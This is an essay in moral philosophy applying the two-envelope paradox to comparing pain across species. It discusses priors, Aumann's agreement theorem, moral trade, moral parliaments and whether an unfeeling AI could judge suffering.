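The same thing could happen without aliens. A commenter on St. Jules's essay points out that each of us feels only our own experiences, and that some people may feel things more intensely than others. Suppose Alan's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as intense as Tom's. If Tom uses his own pain as the unit, he should count Alan's as 1.25 times as bad, and Alan should do the same for Tom. Perfect altruists who reasoned like this would keep giving way to one another and make mistakes as a result. Most of us would say that Tom has no reason to think he feels less than other people do, so he should count Alan as an equal.

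### Paying to change one's mind

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argues that favouring the other side in this way is irrational. For example, a woman who has lost all her memories, including what pain and pleasure are like, might have to choose between helping a human and helping an alien. She thinks the alien might count twice as much as the human, the same, or half as much. She has no reason to favour either, so she doesn't mind which she helps. She picks the alien, then switches to the human when someone offers her a penny to do so.

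Later she stubs her toe, and from then on she uses that pain as her unit. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the alien's expected weight is (2 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.17, so she pays two pennies to switch back to the alien. She is back where she started but a penny poorer, and anyone could have predicted this without knowing how much her toe would hurt.

St. Jules replies that none of us is in the position of the person with the pennies. We have felt pain for as long as we have thought about it, so we use human units from the start and nobody can profit from our switching to them. He adds that she knows she will have human experiences, so she could work out that she would later use human units, and she would then favour the alien all along. She would keep her penny, but consistently favouring the alien might still be a mistake.

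In another version, someone can remember a stubbed toe but has forgotten which species they belong to. St. Jules suggests that this person should give the remembered pain the same value in either case. Let it be worth 1, and suppose that the other species' stubbed toes are equally likely to be half or twice as bad, so that they are worth 1.25 on average. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of being human should value a human's stubbed toe at

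0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125,

and an alien's at the same figure. On learning that they are human, they should value the human's toe at 1 and the alien's at 1.25. They will then pay to help the alien, but by their own calculation they get something for their money, since they now expect to do 1.25 units of good instead of 1.125.

Holding the remembered pain fixed seems right, because it hurt as much as it did whatever the species of the one who felt it. The even odds are doubtful, because the calculation uses them whether the toe hardly hurt or was agony.

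### How much did it hurt?

If someone opens an envelope and finds $100, and the other envelope holds either $50 or $200, what they should do depends on their prior, meaning the probabilities they gave to the possible amounts before they looked. The $50 and $200 needn't be equally likely. For example, if they know that whoever filled the envelopes had only $150 to spend, the other one must hold $50.

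Shiller thinks evaluators can learn from their own experience, much as you can learn from looking inside your envelope in the two-envelope puzzle. The human and the alien each know what their own kind of pain is like, so they have different evidence, and it isn't so strange if they reach different conclusions. titotal answers that their positions are still symmetrical, and that knowing the amount in your own envelope isn't enough to solve the original puzzle. But on Shiller's view, what you find inside can give you a reason to switch or a reason not to.

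Suppose, for example, that a stubbed toe can cause 1, 2 or 4 units of pain. The human and the alien agree that four possibilities are equally likely, and each knows only how much their own toe hurts.

| Human's pain | Alien's pain | Whom the human would help | Whom the alien would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The alien | The human |
| 2 | 1 | The alien | The human |
| 2 | 4 | The alien | The alien |
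| 4 | 2 | The human | The human |

A human who feels 1 knows that the alien feels 2, and helps the alien. A human who feels 2 knows that the alien feels either 1 or 4, which averages 2.5, and again helps the alien. But a human who feels 4 knows that the alien feels only 2, and so keeps the help. Over the four possibilities, this human relieves an average of

(2 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.75

units of pain. Always helping the human would relieve only (1 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25, and always helping the alien would relieve 2.25 as well. So it is worth paying something to act on what the toe reveals, but a rule of always favouring the other species does no better than tossing a coin.

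The example also suggests what is wrong with the rescue. Let *H* be the human's value and *A* the alien's. If the human ought to expect *A* to be greater than *H* whatever *H* turns out to be, then averaging over all the values of *H* gives E(*A*) > E(*H*). If the alien ought always to expect the opposite, then E(*H*) > E(*A*). Both can't be true, so two evaluators with the same prior can't both be right to favour the other whatever they feel. (The proof fails if the averages are infinite, but it is hard to see why anyone should expect infinite pain from a toe.)

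Shiller makes a related point about Finnveden's story. Suppose the worst a human toe can hurt is *N*. If a woman who felt *N* would still think the alien's toe might hurt twice as much, then her prior must allow aliens to feel pains as bad as 2*N*, which humans never feel. Such a prior favours aliens before she has felt anything, so she should have refused the first penny. She could avoid this by giving every amount of pain a probability of zero, but she would then learn something she had given no chance. Shiller says that this leads to predictable losses for reasons unrelated to envelopes.

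He also defends the rescue by comparing it with a bet. For a dollar, you can buy a 25% chance of ten cents, a 50% chance of a dollar and a 25% chance of ten dollars. The bet is worth $3.025 on average, so it looks good. Shiller then replaces the dollars with lives, one step at a time, and keeps the odds the same. Someone who insists on treating the human and the alien as equals will eventually have to refuse a bet with those odds, which Shiller thinks is at least as strange as the original result. He is right that the rescue follows from the odds. But we can count neurons, and if the human and the alien share a prior about how many neurons spacefaring creatures have, they can't both be entitled to those odds whatever their own number is.

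In the top two rows of the table, the human and the alien disagree even though both reason perfectly. Suppose they tell each other whom they would help. If the true amounts are 1 and 2, the alien has felt 2 and thinks the human has felt either 1 or 4. A human who had felt 4 would want to help the human, but this one wants to help the alien, so the alien infers that the human felt 1. The alien then changes its mind and they agree. In the second row, the human changes its mind in the same way. Once they have spoken, they always help whoever is in more pain, and relieve an average of (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3 units.

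This is an instance of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start with the same prior, and each knows what the other has concluded, knows that the other knows this, and so on, then they must have reached the same conclusion. St. Jules doubts that the theorem would lead humans and aliens to agree, because experiences are private. But in this example neither had to describe a pain, because each only needed to know the other's choice. His other doubt, that they might start with different priors, seems more serious.

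### Expecting a pain nobody has felt

Finnveden agrees that a prior would solve the problem, but says he has never seen anyone use one. Using one would mean asking how much pain you would have expected a stubbed toe to cause before you had ever felt anything. With a sensible prior, there should be about an even chance that your experiences turn out more intense than you expected. If they do, you should treat this as crucial evidence that humans matter more compared with animals.

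He thinks nobody tries this because it doesn't make sense. Like Tomasik, he considers the weight of an animal's experience a question about values, so on his view there are no common units for a prior to use. The table has the same weakness, because it puts the human's pain and the alien's pain on one numerical scale, and the two evaluators had no shared scale when they began to argue about units.

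A realist about pain needn't accept all of this. If the alien's toe really hurts twice as much as the human's, someone can reasonably wonder whether it does without having a number for either pain. But probabilities for the ratio aren't enough. In the table, the alien's pain is equally likely to be half or twice the human's, just as in the original puzzle. It helped the human to know whether 2 was a lot or a little. The earlier commenter claimed that no amount of pain would surprise an unfeeling robot. If the same is true of someone who has never felt pain, then we can't learn from feeling pain whether ours is at the high end of the scale, and we again have even odds and two possible units.

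### Suffering and a-suffering

In another reply, which doesn't need a prior, St. Jules suggests that the human and the alien may care about slightly different things. He calls the alien's condition a-suffering. It resembles human suffering, but it may lack some of its functions or have additional ones. The human cares about suffering and whatever is enough like it, while the alien cares about a-suffering and whatever is enough like that. St. Jules thinks their disagreement is then no more troubling than one between a hedonist and a desire theorist.

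Shiller uses an example about money to show when this would make sense. Spencer and Trish can each take one of the two envelopes. Spencer cares only about how his money compares with Trish's, so he would rather have $2 when she has $1 than $500 when she has $1,000. He should therefore take whichever envelope she leaves, because on average it will hold 1.25 times as much as hers. Similarly, a human who cared about alien suffering only as a multiple of human suffering would be right to favour the alien. But this is an odd thing for an impartial person to want, because people who want less suffering usually care about how much there is, not how it compares with their own.

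The commenter who pressed St. Jules on this offers a case in which everyone wants the same thing. Two people think giving out bed nets is equally likely to do twice as much good as treating children for worms or half as much. One studies bed nets, the other studies worms, and each becomes 10% more effective in their own field. But each now measures good in units of their own field and expects the other field to do 1.25 times as much, so they swap. If bed nets do *B* units of good and deworming does *D*, they achieve *B* + *D* instead of the 1.1*B* + 1.1*D* they would have achieved without swapping, so the swap is a mistake whatever *B* and *D* are.

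These two people agree about what matters, so a difference in values can't explain their swap. The rescue in space is similar, because titotal stipulated that only neurons count. St. Jules's reply works better when suffering and a-suffering differ. But the more they differ, the less reason the human has to expect a-suffering to contain 1.25 times as much of what humans care about.

Evaluators with different experiences might agree more if they could share those experiences. St. Jules says we can't at present fully explain human suffering to an alien or let an alien feel it, and that if this became possible, the two sides could agree much more. One shared experience might be enough to begin comparing their values. Shiller describes a similar way to compare moral theories, using hedonism and a theory he calls hedonism+, in which pleasure and pain matter for exactly the same reasons but autonomy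 matters too. Because pain matters in the same way in both theories, we can measure autonomy on the same scale by asking how much pain would be worth accepting for it under hedonism+.

Using common ground this way can change the answer a lot. A reader of Shiller's post asks about an example in which a project for animals does 500 units of good if hedonism is true and 1 if it is false, while a health project for humans does 1 if hedonism is true and 1,000 if it is false. At even odds, the anim

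 project averages 250.5 and the human project 500.5. Shiller replies that a theory which adds human flourishing to hedonism should still count the animals' pain at 500, which makes the averages 500 and 500.5. A human and an alien could also use a burn as common ground, but they would first need to find out that burns felt the same to both of them.

### A judge that has never felt anything

If each side is attached to its own pain, the unfeeling robot might seem a fairer judge, because it has no pain of its own to use as a unit. St. Jules allows that an artificial intelligence could be in the position of Finnveden's woman before her memories return. It would have to work out what suffering is by studying humans, aliens and chickens.

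If an evaluator that feels nothing knew that an alien's toe hurt twice as much as a human's, its lack of feeling wouldn't matter. Like any other evaluator, it has trouble with units only when it is unsure of the ratio between the two pains.

For one human and one alien, the robot could use their combined pain as the unit, as with the total in the two envelopes. Each would then average half the total, and the robot would save whoever was closer. But this rule works badly when the possibilities aren't symmetrical. In Karnofsky's example, a chicken counts either 1% as much as a human or not at all, at even odds. If the total covers one human and one chicken, the chicken's average share is about 0.005 of the human's. If it covers one human and 300 chickens, and a chicken counts 1% as much as a human, the chickens together make up 3 of a total of 4. Each chicken's share is then 0.0025 if chickens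 count and 0 if they don't, which averages 0.00125. The human's share is 0.25 or 1, which averages 0.625. Each chicken therefore counts for 0.002 of a human, although nobody thinks that adding chickens makes each one feel less.

St. Jules doubts that a judge like this could settle on a single scale without an arbitrary choice. He thinks it should keep several scales, perhaps including the human's and the alien's, and use a method that doesn't require converting between them. He also wonders whether it would be judging the same thing. Probably no human has formed an idea of suffering without first suffering, and an idea a robot built entirely from observation might refer to something else. A realist can answer that a blind physicist can still study light, but the physicist has instruments that respond to light, and other people can check the readings. The robot can only observe what creatures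 do and what happens in their brains.

### Acting without agreement

People who can't agree about whose pain is worse may still have to decide what to do. One option is to commit before gathering evidence. The commenter with the bed nets would act as though they had already made the promise they would predictably have wanted to make. If both researchers had promised to stay in the field they studied, they would have kept the benefit of their expertise.

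But such a promise can waste information. In the table, a human who had promised always to help humans would relieve an average of 2.25 units of pain instead of 2.75. St. Jules objects that you would be committing to something you knew you would regret whatever you found out. He would rather have a policy that varied with the evidence. He does see some appeal in staying in your current field, because you know that if you had studied the other one, you would have found reasons to prefer this one, and perhaps that should count for something. We can't design the best flexible policy without a prior, but a simple promise doesn't need one, which is probably its main advantage.

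The human and the alien could also trade. Suppose a human doctor and an alien doctor each have one dose of painkiller. A dose relieves 1.1 units of pain when the doctor treats a patient of their own species and 1 unit when they treat a patient of the other. The human doctor thinks an alien's pain counts 1.25 times as much as a human's, and the alien doctor thinks the reverse. Without a trade, each will treat a patient of the other species.

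| | Value by the human doctor's reckoning | Value by the alien doctor's reckoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each treats the other species | 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 |
| Each treats their own species | 1.1 + 1.375 = 2.475 | 1.375 + 1.1 = 2.475 |

Both doctors prefer the second arrangement, so they can agree to it without agreeing about whose pain is worse. St. Jules calls this moral trade, and he thinks it makes the disagreement between humans and aliens much less troubling.

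Trade requires a partner who can bargain and keep a promise. It is less useful in the rescue, where the rescuers can save only one friend and have nothing to exchange, though they might agree to toss a coin or to save whoever is closer. It is no use to a chicken, which can't offer anything in return. And the two doctors might never be able to communicate. St. Jules finds some appeal in acausal trade, in which each side does its part because it expects a distant partner it can't affect to reason in the same way. He thinks we should expect such partners to exist in an infinite universe. But few people would want their treatment of chickens to depend on this kind of trade.

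One person can use a moral parliament alone by giving some seats to the human unit and some to the alien unit and letting the factions bargain, as Tomasik does with his views about animals. In practice, St. Jules suggests, someone might divide their money into separate funds: one for humans, one for mammals and birds, one for all vertebrates, one for all animals, and one for the possibility that almost everything has a mind. If each fund's size depends on how plausible its view is, the donor doesn't have to say how many chickens are worth one human.

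The drawback is that the parliament may ignore how much is at stake. A faction with a tenth of the seats might get a tenth of the money whether it thinks ten lives or ten million depend on the decision. People who worry about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes will welcome this. Others will see it as a failure to do the most good, particularly if one of the funds could achieve a great deal with a little more money. Someone also has to decide which units deserve seats, and the human and the alien may disagree about that.

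We could instead start from what each being cares about. Tom wants his shoulder to stop hurting, and his mother wants that too. She wouldn't be satisfied with a drug that merely stopped her worrying about him. We would give each of these concerns some weight on behalf of whoever has it, without converting everyone's pain into a common unit. St. Jules considers a view like this, on which any being that finds its own suffering bad has a perspective that counts, as does a person who objects to exploitation or one who thinks there should be fewer people in the world.

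St. Jules notes that this wouldn't lead to the calculation in chicken units that made one human worth 500,050 chickens, because chickens don't compare species impartially. A chicken that is afraid of people might give their welfare no weight, or count it as bad. We could ask what a chicken would think if it were intelligent and impartial, but he finds this speculative and weird, and isn't sure we should.

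This approach has several drawbacks. A child whose parents love her gets extra weight from their concern, so an orphan would count for less. If we can't compare how strongly different beings care, we often can't use the approach to decide what to do. If we take everyone's claims about the stakes at face value, fanatics who consider something infinitely important will outweigh everyone else. We could prevent that by giving each being's concerns the same total range, but then a thousand shrimps would outweigh a human by a thousand to one, if shrimps care about anything. St. Jules is also reluctant to defer this much to other perspectives, because he might have to abandon moral views he thinks are right.

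Still, what each being cares about is a fact about that being. A human and an alien who knew enough could draw up the same list of everyone's concerns. But they would also need to decide how much each concern should count, and if they did so by comparing it with their own pain, their judgments would again depend on their own experience.
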